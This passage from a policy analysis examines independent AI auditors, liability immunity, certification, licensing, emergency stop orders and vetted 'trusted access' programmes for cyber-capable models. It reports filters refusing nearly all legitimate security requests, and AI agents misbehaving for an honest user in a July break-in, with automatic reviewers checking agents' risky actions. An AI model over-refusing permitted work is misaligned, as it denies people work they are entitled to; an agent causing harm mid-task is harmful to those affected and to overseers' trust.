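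A developer may not make a compliance auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The bill's section on IVOs contains no matching ban, so any such limit on IVOs would have to come from the conflict-of-interest rules that Commerce writes. Even a complete ban on result-based fees would leave the bigger incentive to please the developer, because an auditor paid the same whatever it finds still wants to be hired again next year.

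The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, would report to Congress every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity, the barriers to entering the market and any threats to their independence, and would recommend changes. This is sensible for an untested market, although the first report would be due a year after enactment, when there might be few IVOs to study.

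### Should assessors be immune from lawsuits?

If an assessed model contributed to a catastrophe, the bill would protect the IVO from almost every claim for the resulting losses. The IVO would only need to have held a licence when it made the assessment. The sole exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct", a term the bill takes from the federal law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. This roughly means intentional wrongdoing despite an obvious and very great risk, so careless work would not qualify.

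A victim would also need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could not demand the IVO's internal documents until the court had ruled on any motion to dismiss. An IVO that had followed the law and Commerce's guidance could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

Suppose that attackers use Heron to help them black out a region, causing $20 billion in damage but no serious injuries, and that Heron's assessor had knowingly signed a false report. The businesses that lost money could not sue the assessor. The bill forbids an IVO from making knowing misrepresentations, and Commerce could revoke its licence, but the fines in that section apply only to developers. The immunity covers claims for loss, so prosecutors could presumably still bring charges under other laws.

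There is a serious case for some protection. Claims after a catastrophe could exceed $1 billion. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Organisations of this size could not pay such a claim and might be unable to insure against it. Without protection, the best-qualified assessors might refuse the work or write reports too hedged to be useful. The IVO also does not build the model or decide to release it. Under this clause, victims could still sue the developer, which usually has far more money.

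The case against immunity is that a developer that chooses and pays its IVO can reward leniency, and the threat of a lawsuit is one of the few things that discourages an IVO from being lenient. Without that threat, the main deterrent is the licence, which works only if Commerce watches closely. Immunity also gives the IVO less reason to do careful work, rather than merely honest work, because it would never owe damages for negligence. The bill makes immunity depend only on the licence. Brundage and colleagues also favour legal protection for auditors, but want it to be targeted, to depend on following established best practices and to avoid leaving a gap in liability.

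The protection seems broader than its purpose requires. Congress could cap an IVO's liability at, say, three years of its fees from the developer, and let victims recover up to that amount if the IVO had been grossly negligent. A small IVO could insure against a claim of that size. Capped liability would do little to compensate the victims of a billion-dollar disaster, but it would give IVOs and their insurers a financial reason to care about the quality of the work.

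### Too few auditors, and where they come from

All these arrangements depend on having enough auditors to choose from. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, described the third-party ecosystem for frontier models as "relatively nascent" and said it had few organisations. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the ecosystem probably had only a few hundred full-time employees, across a handful of non-profits and government institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute alone had more than 100 technical staff.

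The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance. Many of them could probably help with records and internal controls, which make up much of a compliance audit, but far fewer could test whether Heron can break into a power company's network. The House bill would let an IVO combine these skills by subcontracting parts of an assessment to specialists. The subcontractors would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and the IVO would remain responsible for the whole report.

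A shortage of auditors also gives the few licensed ones more power. Once the first IVO was licensed, every existing very large developer would have a year before assessments became compulsory, even if that IVO could take only one of them. If no other IVOs qualified in time, the remaining developers could not comply. Commerce would also find it hard to revoke a bad IVO's licence if doing so left several companies with no assessor. Public money could ease the shortage. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to pay for new capacity through grants and competitions, and to consider expanding their own evaluation institutes.

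New auditors need to know how frontier models work, and the developers employ many of the people who do. Someone who leaves Northmoor to audit it may have to judge a safeguard she helped design, or may still own Northmoor shares. An auditor who hopes to work at Northmoor next year has a different reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions.

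Long waiting periods would make the shortage worse, especially if they kept former laboratory staff out of auditing altogether. A narrower rule could bar people from auditing their former employer for two years but let them audit its competitors. That would keep their expertise in use, though a competitor might object to opening its files to someone who had just left a rival. For moves the other way, the rule could stop auditors from joining a company within a year or two of auditing it. This would deter some good candidates from becoming auditors, because a developer can usually pay much more than a non-profit.

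## Certificates, licences and stop orders: what follows from passing or failing

If an independent auditor finds that Heron's filter is too weak, somebody still has to act on the finding. Depending on the law, Northmoor might only have to publish a summary, or it might have to switch the model off. The table lists the possible consequences, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Consequence | Who decides | What it changes | Who mostly pays for a mistake |
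|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | Readers | The developer's reputation | The public, if nobody acts on a bad report |
| Voluntary certificate | A private certifier | What the developer can advertise | Customers who read too much into it |
| Certificate that buyers or insurers demand | Each buyer or insurer | Access to sales or insurance | The buyer after a wrong pass; the developer after a wrong fail |
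| Safe harbour | The certifier, within limits set by law | How easily victims can sue | Victims, who may get no compensation |
| Presumption of legal compliance | The developer claims it; a regulator or court can reject it | Who has to prove what | The public, until somebody disproves compliance |
| Registration | The developer files; the regulator keeps the list | Whether operating is lawful | Hardly anyone, since nobody judges safety |
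| Licence | A regulator, before training or release | Whether the model may exist or go on sale | The public after a wrong pass; the developer and its customers after a wrong refusal |
| Stop order | A regulator, once it sees a danger | Whether use may continue | As for a licence, but customers already depend on the model |

The order is approximate. Registration is compulsory but involves no judgement about safety, while a large customer's demand for a certificate can cost a developer more than many fines.

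### What an ISO certificate covers

The best-known AI certificate is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard ISO and the IEC published in December 2023. It certifies a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI work. To get one, Northmoor would have to decide which parts of the company the system covers, assess the risks and the effects on people, and consider 38 listed controls, explaining any it left out. It would also have to audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An outside certifier would first read the documents and then check whether staff followed them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a lighter check each year.

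None of this requires the certifier to find out whether Heron can break into a network. Northmoor could identify that danger, record that its managers had accepted it, and keep its certificate. It could also seek certification for the division that sells the API and leave out the one that trains the models, so a careful buyer reads the certificate's scope first.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, including what their auditors must know and how much time they must spend on an audit. National accreditation bodies can check certifiers against it. This should make certifiers' work more comparable, but the certificate still covers only the management system.

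Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have obtained certificates for particular cloud services and AI products. These certificates save corporate buyers from asking each supplier the same long list of questions, but they provide little information about catastrophic risk. In February 2026, Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause development without breaching the standard, because the standard does not require such a commitment.

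### Why the EU does not certify frontier models

European product law has a stronger kind of certificate. Before selling a high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment. The provider documents the system, checks it against the AI Act's requirements, signs a declaration that it complies and attaches the CE mark. For most standalone systems, the provider does all this itself.

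Some systems must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work. This applies to certain biometric systems if the provider has not fully applied official standards, and to products such as many medical devices, whose own laws already require outside assessment. The notified body examines the documents and the provider's quality controls, and can later suspend or withdraw its certificate. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

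Heron would go through none of this, because conformity assessment depends on an intended purpose. An assessor can check whether hiring software is accurate enough for hiring and whether a person can overrule it, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to measure it against. The Act therefore sets separate duties for providers of such models, and the AI Office supervises compliance directly. If another company builds Heron into a hiring tool, that company must assess the tool, but nobody will have certified that Heron is safe from misuse by hackers.

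Following an official European standard creates a presumption of compliance, which will also apply to general-purpose models once such a standard exists for them. This presumption is weaker than a licence, because a developer can comply in other ways, and weaker than immunity, because the regulator can still find a breach.

### California's argument over legal protection

An early version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private certifiers. A certificate would have been a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage caused by the model, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Fathom, an outside group, promoted the bill as its sponsor.

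The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) calls the legal protection that certification would give near total immunity. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and a pedestrian dies. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the software's developer. The committee also expected certifiers to lower their standards to win clients. Fathom had told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify as certifiers.

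Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. The bill then stalled in committee on 23 May 2025, according to Plural Policy. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said in Axios' *Bill spotlight* that a refined version would return in 2026 with a different type of legal protection.

By January 2026 the bill called the certifiers IVOs and provided for a state commission on AI standards (the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026)). In June, McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced that they would amend SB 813 and her AB 1405 to work together (MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026)). At that point the commission was to write two sets of standards, one for complying with state law and one for going well beyond it. The Assembly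 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that no seven commissioners could know enough about medicine, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI.

The final law contains neither the commission nor the two sets of standards. Governor Newsom signed both bills on 9 September, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs, and expressly states that no developer has to hire one. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people may not audit the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California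 enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

California has therefore regulated the auditors of frontier developers before requiring those developers to have an audit. An earlier draft of SB 53 required a yearly audit, but the enacted version does not. The Assembly committee saw some logic in starting with the auditors, because business groups had resisted audit requirements by arguing that the profession barely existed. OpenAI supported both new laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, still opposed them for creating a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were developing.

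To see how much the legal protection changed, suppose attackers use Heron to destroy a hospital's records, and the hospital sues Northmoor for carelessness. Under the first version of SB 813, Northmoor would show its certificate and win unless the hospital could prove intentional misconduct. Under the second, the court would presume Northmoor had been careful, but the hospital could overcome this with evidence that managers had ignored warnings. Under the enacted law, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the court weighs it with the other evidence.

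The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good standards. If they were right, the enacted clause gives developers very little. Supporters of stronger protection can reasonably reply that a voluntary scheme needs to offer developers something. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the 2025 bill for managing risk predictably without heavy-handed regulation, but warned against deciding too early who should certify companies' efforts.

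Suppose Heron causes an average of $10 million of harm a year, all of which courts would make Northmoor pay for if it were uncertified, and certification costs $2 million a year. If certification gave Northmoor a defence that defeated 90% of claims, Northmoor would save $9 million a year and would sign up. If it instead provided an audit report that persuaded the court in 10% of cases, Northmoor would save only $1 million and would not sign up unless customers or insurers also rewarded the certificate.

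But victims would pay for the stronger defence. Even if the certifier's advice prevented a fifth of the harm, victims would suffer $8 million of losses and recover only $800,000. California was right to reject that bargain, though it should expect few volunteers as a result. The rebuttable presumption looks like a better compromise, provided the state first has standards worth meeting.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a narrower safe harbour. Companies had a defence if they found and cured their own violations and otherwise followed NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. This defence rewarded companies for looking for problems, whereas SB 813's original defence would have protected companies that avoided looking.

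### Should anyone need permission to release a model?

Licensing frontier models had prominent supporters early on. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he favoured an agency to license the most capable models. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023), written partly by employees of leading AI companies, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means of enforcing compliance. It also discussed licences for releasing frontier models, and possibly for training them, but acknowledged that licensing could entrench the companies that already had models.

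Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that comes close to licensing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would make Department of Energy testing compulsory for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over weights, code and training data on request. Those that released a model without complying, including by publishing its weights, would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

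As described there, the bill requires developers to take part in the tests before releasing a model, but sets no score that the model must reach. Northmoor could hand over everything, receive an alarming report on Heron and still be free to sell the model. Real licensing might come later, because the Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing requirements, based on the test results.

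Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quotes. He compared frontier models with aircraft and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards. OpenAI now wants mandatory evaluation without regulators deciding on release, a retreat from Altman's position in 2023. In September it asked Congress for independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The difference between the two companies matters most when a bad test result is disputed, because someone then has to decide whether the model is released.

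The case for giving that decision to a regulator is that Northmoor receives the revenue from Heron but would bear only part of the cost of a catastrophe. If an attack caused $1 trillion in damage, Northmoor would go bankrupt long before paying for it all. The case against is that a regulator is biased towards refusing models. The public would blame it for approving a model that caused a disaster, but few people would notice the benefits lost when it refused a safe one. The tests are also too immature to settle many disputes.

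Delay makes the choice harder. Suppose that a better model will replace Heron 12 months after Heron's planned release, even if a licensing review delays that release. A two-month review would then cost a sixth of Heron's $5 billion of benefits, about $833 million. If the review halved the chance of the possible $1 trillion catastrophe, it would prevent an expected loss of $500 million on the optimistic assessor's estimate of 0.1%, and $4 billion on the other assessor's estimate of 0.8%. The two-month review is therefore worthwhile only if the second assessor is nearer the truth. A one-month review that worked equally well would cost about $417 million and be worthwhile on either estimate. A licensing authority would therefore need enough staff to work quickly, and few proposals specify where those staff would come from.

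Even a good licence cannot cover what users discover later. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted by Biometric Update, says the same of testing before release and wants developers to report harmful events afterwards too.

### Registration and emergency orders in the House bill

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, combines compulsory registration with a power to stop a model in an emergency, but it contains no licence for models.

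A large developer would register by filing its names, addresses, main owners and contact details every year, and paying a fee that covers the cost of running the register. Registration would mainly give the government a way to contact the developer. The Commerce Department could not refuse registration on the grounds that it thought Heron was dangerous. The fine for operating without registration would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a very large developer would barely notice.

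The emergency power in section 8 is far stronger. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A narrow order might stop Northmoor's own agents from using Heron on internet-connected networks, bar certain customers, or allow use only while a particular safeguard was running. By default, an order would also cover modified versions of Heron and later models trained largely on its outputs, so Northmoor could not avoid the order by making a small change to Heron and renaming it.

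The process starts with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary must normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but may skip this if the danger is too close. If Northmoor received an order on 1 March and used all its time to ask for a hearing, the latest dates would be these:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Northmoor receives the order and must comply |
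| 4 March | The Secretary sends a copy to Congress |
| 11 March | Northmoor asks for a hearing |
| 10 April | The Secretary decides after the hearing |
| 15 April | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |

A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding based on current facts. Northmoor could apply at any point to have an order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. The fine for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day, a thousand times the fine for failing to register, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

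The definition is looser than King suggests in presenting this as a power for the department to use only when a catastrophe threatens. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk only has to be a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary stop a model because it carried such a chance today, even if no attack was near and an IVO had concluded that the model's benefits outweighed its risks. The courts may read "imminent" more strictly, but Congress could easily fix the definition first.

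The bill's evidence requirement also has a weakness. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the Secretary has published. If there are none, the bill requires no such assessment, so the department could make its job easier by publishing nothing. A duty to publish methods would remove this incentive.

Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. If the provisional order lapsed without a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims against it. If Heron earned $10 million a day, a mistaken 45-day suspension would cost Northmoor $450 million in revenue, and the bill provides no compensation. Northmoor's customers would also lose their service.

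Some of this severity is unavoidable. The agents behind the July break-in did most of their damage within days, and a court case would have taken longer. The bill also limits the executive, because section 8 would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A company would at least know the procedure and the deadlines. Still, letting a judge review a provisional order after two weeks would protect developers from a careless or politically motivated Secretary without slowing the first response.

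### Costs, small companies and capture

Nobody has good figures for what all this would cost a frontier developer. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that an average high-risk system, costing about €170,000 to build, would need €6,000–7,000 of compliance work and another €3,000–7,500 for verification, together roughly 5–9% of the system's cost. A company without a quality management system might also pay up to €330,000 to set one up. These estimates predate the final law and concern much simpler products than Heron.

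The cost figures for frontier models range from METR's $400,000 in computing credits for investigating one incident to Anthropic's $1 billion for embedded evaluators. METR's figure excludes the investigators' time, and Anthropic's goes well beyond what any law requires.

King answers worries about cost by saying that the House bill's tiers match the work to the risk and require nothing of companies without frontier models. This is mostly convincing. A company at the threshold for very large developers spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI. A yearly compliance audit would add 0.15% to that if it cost $5 million, and all the company's outside reviews would add 0.6% if they cost $20 million.

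The burden is heavier near the bottom of the middle tier. A company there may spend $333 million a year on AI but earn less than $17 million, so a $5 million audit would take 30% of its revenue. It could probably still afford the audit, since investors are already paying for the computing. But the audit would take up ten times as large a share of its spending as of the bigger company's, so a developer just below the threshold would have a reason to stay there.

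Thresholds also don't protect small companies from indirect costs. If hospitals start to demand ISO certificates from every supplier of AI software, a company with 12 employees will need one even though no law requires it. Differences between states also add costs. TechNet, a technology trade group, told the Assembly committee that Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own versions of independent verification, and that companies might face incompatible sets of best practices.

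Capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it, is harder to measure. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The state needs the engineers' knowledge, but small companies, unlike large ones, usually cannot spare staff for years of meetings. Certifiers also have their own interests. Fathom's *Open Letter* says that philanthropists fund the organisation and that it takes no corporate donations. This answers the charge that developers control it, but Fathom would still have gained influence, and perhaps fees, from a law that made certificates a defence in court.

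Licensing is most at risk of capture because established companies could use it to keep competitors out altogether. If regulators copied the leading developers' existing practices into the licence conditions, a newcomer with a cheaper and equally safe method would first have to persuade the regulators to change the rules. Letting applicants prove safety by any sound method would reduce this problem, but regulators would need enough expertise to judge unfamiliar methods.

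## Access decided by developers: staged release and vetted users

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can decide who uses the model without waiting for a regulator, and can change that decision later. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) described this approach when it was still new. The developer limits what users can do with the model, and must also stop them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to escape those limits. Shevlane expected the approach to work best through cloud services, because a developer has less control over software on a customer's own machine.

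OpenAI took a simpler precaution in 2019, when it published its GPT-2 model in four sizes over nine months, but it could not withdraw any of them once they were published. In the staged releases of 2026, developers instead gradually widen the group of users and reserve the most sensitive abilities for people they have vetted, a practice called trusted access.

### How a developer controls use

Suppose a customer asks Northmoor's model, Heron, to break into another company's network. Northmoor has several chances to prevent this. It can refuse accounts from some countries or ask for proof of identity before opening one. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected OpenAI's check on organisations to require a photo ID from a permitted country. Northmoor's usage policy forbids attacks, so the company can close the account of anyone who attempts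 one. Northmoor's filter may block the request, or Heron may refuse it. OpenAI's filters can also slow a request or send it to a different model.

Finally, Northmoor can store and review conversations, because a series of requests may reveal a purpose that no single request does. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default for this reason, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

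Trusted access relaxes some of these controls for some users. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and reserves Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. OpenAI also trains separate models for security work. The latest, GPT-6 Cyber, went to a small group of approved customers on 5 November, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). Google's Fairwind programme offers vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

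### From 50 partners to open applications

Anthropic itself picked the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in important software. On 2 June it added about 150 more, in over 15 countries. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company's reasoning: a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This reasoning favours the makers of widely used software. A small town's water utility would not meet that standard, but it would benefit if the maker of its control software did.

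Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published the same day, that it knew of no developer with safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, as South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported. Anthropic seems to have settled for strong but imprecise safeguards. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls the safeguards on its public models conservative and says that they block most cyber work.

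That October announcement also let security professionals apply for three levels of access. OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two levels. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's guide. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it unlocks | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No offensive testing |
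| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users; review involves the US government |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work, with fewer refusals | Newest general models keep standard safeguards |
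| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, specialised models | GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |

### One application, step by step

Hospitals pay Larkfield, a hypothetical 12-person firm, to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. The firm wants Anthropic's Red Team Access.

1. **Identify the firm.** An administrator submits one application for the whole company, with its legal name, address and registration number. The administrator also shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.
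2. **Prove that it does this work.** A recognised testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw would be enough. Without one, Larkfield must have been registered for at least a year and publish information about its services. It also needs two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.
3. **Vouch for its own security.** Larkfield attests that it uses phishing-resistant logins, controls its staff's devices and carries out background checks, among other things.
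4. **Wait.** Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but says that high demand is making reviews slower. If Larkfield qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that in the meantime.
5. **Apply again for client work.** The first approval covers only Larkfield's own systems. Testing hospitals needs a second one, which takes about a week. The hospitals may then receive finished reports, but may not give the model instructions or see its raw output.
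6. **Switch it on.** The administrator assigns access to the staff who need it.

Claude will then help Larkfield write exploits and simulate attacks. Some activities remain forbidden at every level, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. If Anthropic turns Larkfield down, the firm can reapply after seven days.

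The second approval makes Anthropic consider the hospitals as well as Larkfield, and it keeps unvetted people from using the model through the firm. The requirement may still seem odd for a firm whose whole business is testing other people's systems.

### What defenders gained from a head start

A model that can find software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so it matters who gets to use it first. If a software maker repairs a flaw before attackers have an equally good model, that model will not help them exploit it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window" that will close when advanced offensive abilities become widely available.

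Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and use. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Human reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. By then Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75.

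Repairs stayed slow. In early June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported 1,596 flaws disclosed and 97 fixed. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger and 2,096 that maintainers knew about but had not confirmed as fixed. If the two counts are comparable, maintainers were fixing about 35 flaws a month and would need five years to clear the backlog. The true pace is probably somewhat faster, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they lacked time to write fixes.

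The head start therefore helps most where the organisation with access also owns the code and employs people to fix it. Organisations do not always need a restricted model to fix flaws. In three weeks, business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code.

One round of searching also does not find every flaw. In November, according to Shao, researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 serious flaws in Firefox and developed exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs many servers. Each more capable model may need its own head start, and the value of that head start will depend on how soon rivals release a similar model.

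### Whether filters and vetting stop the right people

Filters can fail by allowing an attacker's request or by blocking a defender's. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) says that many defenders have had high refusal rates from frontier models. The clearest figures come from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which reports how often the company's models complied in tests with requests for advanced security work, such as combining several exploits or getting past a login system.

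| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The public version refused nearly everything, which hinders authorised testers as well as criminals. Blue access barely changed the result, because it removes OpenAI's outside filters but the model's own training still makes it refuse. Individuals cannot apply for Red access, so independent researchers were effectively shut out of this kind of work, whatever their credentials. The test provides little evidence about Blue users' everyday tasks, such as reviewing code, and it was not designed to measure how well the safeguards resist a determined attacker.

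Filters can have a much smaller effect on performance outside security work. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the 0.7-point gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The effect is much larger in some fields, however. In August, Anthropic said that its Fable models would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development, so researchers in those areas had to use its Opus models.

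Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, where researchers can apply to use Mythos 5.2. OpenAI restricts its version to selected institutions that already have service agreements with it, and reviews their biosafety and security controls. The company acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. These programmes exist mainly to let useful research continue. The argument for a head start is weaker in biology, since a company can release a software fix in days but cannot develop and distribute a vaccine that fast.

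There is much less evidence on whether vetting keeps attackers out. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a programme and 20 of them intend harm. If the checks catch 90% of the attackers and wrongly reject 5% of the others, the programme admits two attackers and turns away 499 honest applicants, who make up more than 96% of those rejected. A stricter check might catch one more attacker but turn away another 499 honest applicants. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the attacker could do and how much those applicants would have prevented. Developers could help to settle this by publishing how many applicants they reject, how many rejections they later reverse and how many approved users they remove for misuse.

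Vetting users also does not protect against a model that misbehaves while working for an honest user, as OpenAI's agents did in the July break-in. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards increase the risk from misalignment as well as misuse. It encourages Daybreak customers to use an automatic reviewer that checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen.

### Who gets chosen and who waits

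Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the selection of users as a new source of power in the security industry. Both developers have a conflict of interest. Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, while other security companies need its approval for each product or service they offer using its restricted access. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers give the model instructions. This restriction is legitimate because Anthropic has not vetted those customers, but a competitor it turned down would find it hard to tell whether the decision was due to caution or self-interest.

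The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists grounds for refusing access, including work that is not defensive, an identity that Anthropic cannot confirm, and customers that are mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. Anthropic also considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. Each ground is sensible, but the last could exclude almost every company in a country, however trustworthy each one is.

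Other countries had to wait for access. The first 50 or so partners were mostly American, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly gained access only with the June expansion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). A few Indian organisations also joined then. Daybreak is still unavailable in some regions. Firefox users everywhere benefit when Mozilla repairs the browser, but a bank in an excluded country gets no such help with software it wrote for itself.

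Developers reply that they are widening access as fast as they safely can. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that protect essential services. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. Anthropic also aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days. The training and support may matter more than the access, because a small hospital without security staff could do little with a list of 400 flaws.

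### Checking the developers' claims

Restricted access makes it harder for outsiders to test what a company says about its model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier rejects the common view that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He also objects that Anthropic asks people to trust its figures but will not release the details behind them. Anthropic answers that publishing details of a flaw before users have installed the fix would help attackers. The industry usually waits 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available, before publishing such details.

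That is a good reason to delay publishing the details, but not to withhold them indefinitely. Some outside evidence also supports Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. OpenAI gave the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, access to an earlier security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. In each case, though, the developer allowed the test. An academic who doubts OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Cyber cannot apply for access as an individual, and her university would need two separate approvals.

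*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith and in the public interest. This would protect people who already have access, but would not admit anyone to a restricted programme. A developer could also add a few places and let a university consortium or public institute fill them. Researchers in those places would meet the same security requirements as everyone else, and the developer could remove them for leaking an exploit but not for publishing an unflattering result.

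### Identity checks and the right to appeal

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security blogger Helton compares this vetting to the "know your customer" checks in which banks confirm who a customer is, learn what normal activity looks like and watch riskier customers more closely. The comparison is apt, and it also shows what users give up, since anonymous researchers cannot take part and the company learns what its approved users are working on.

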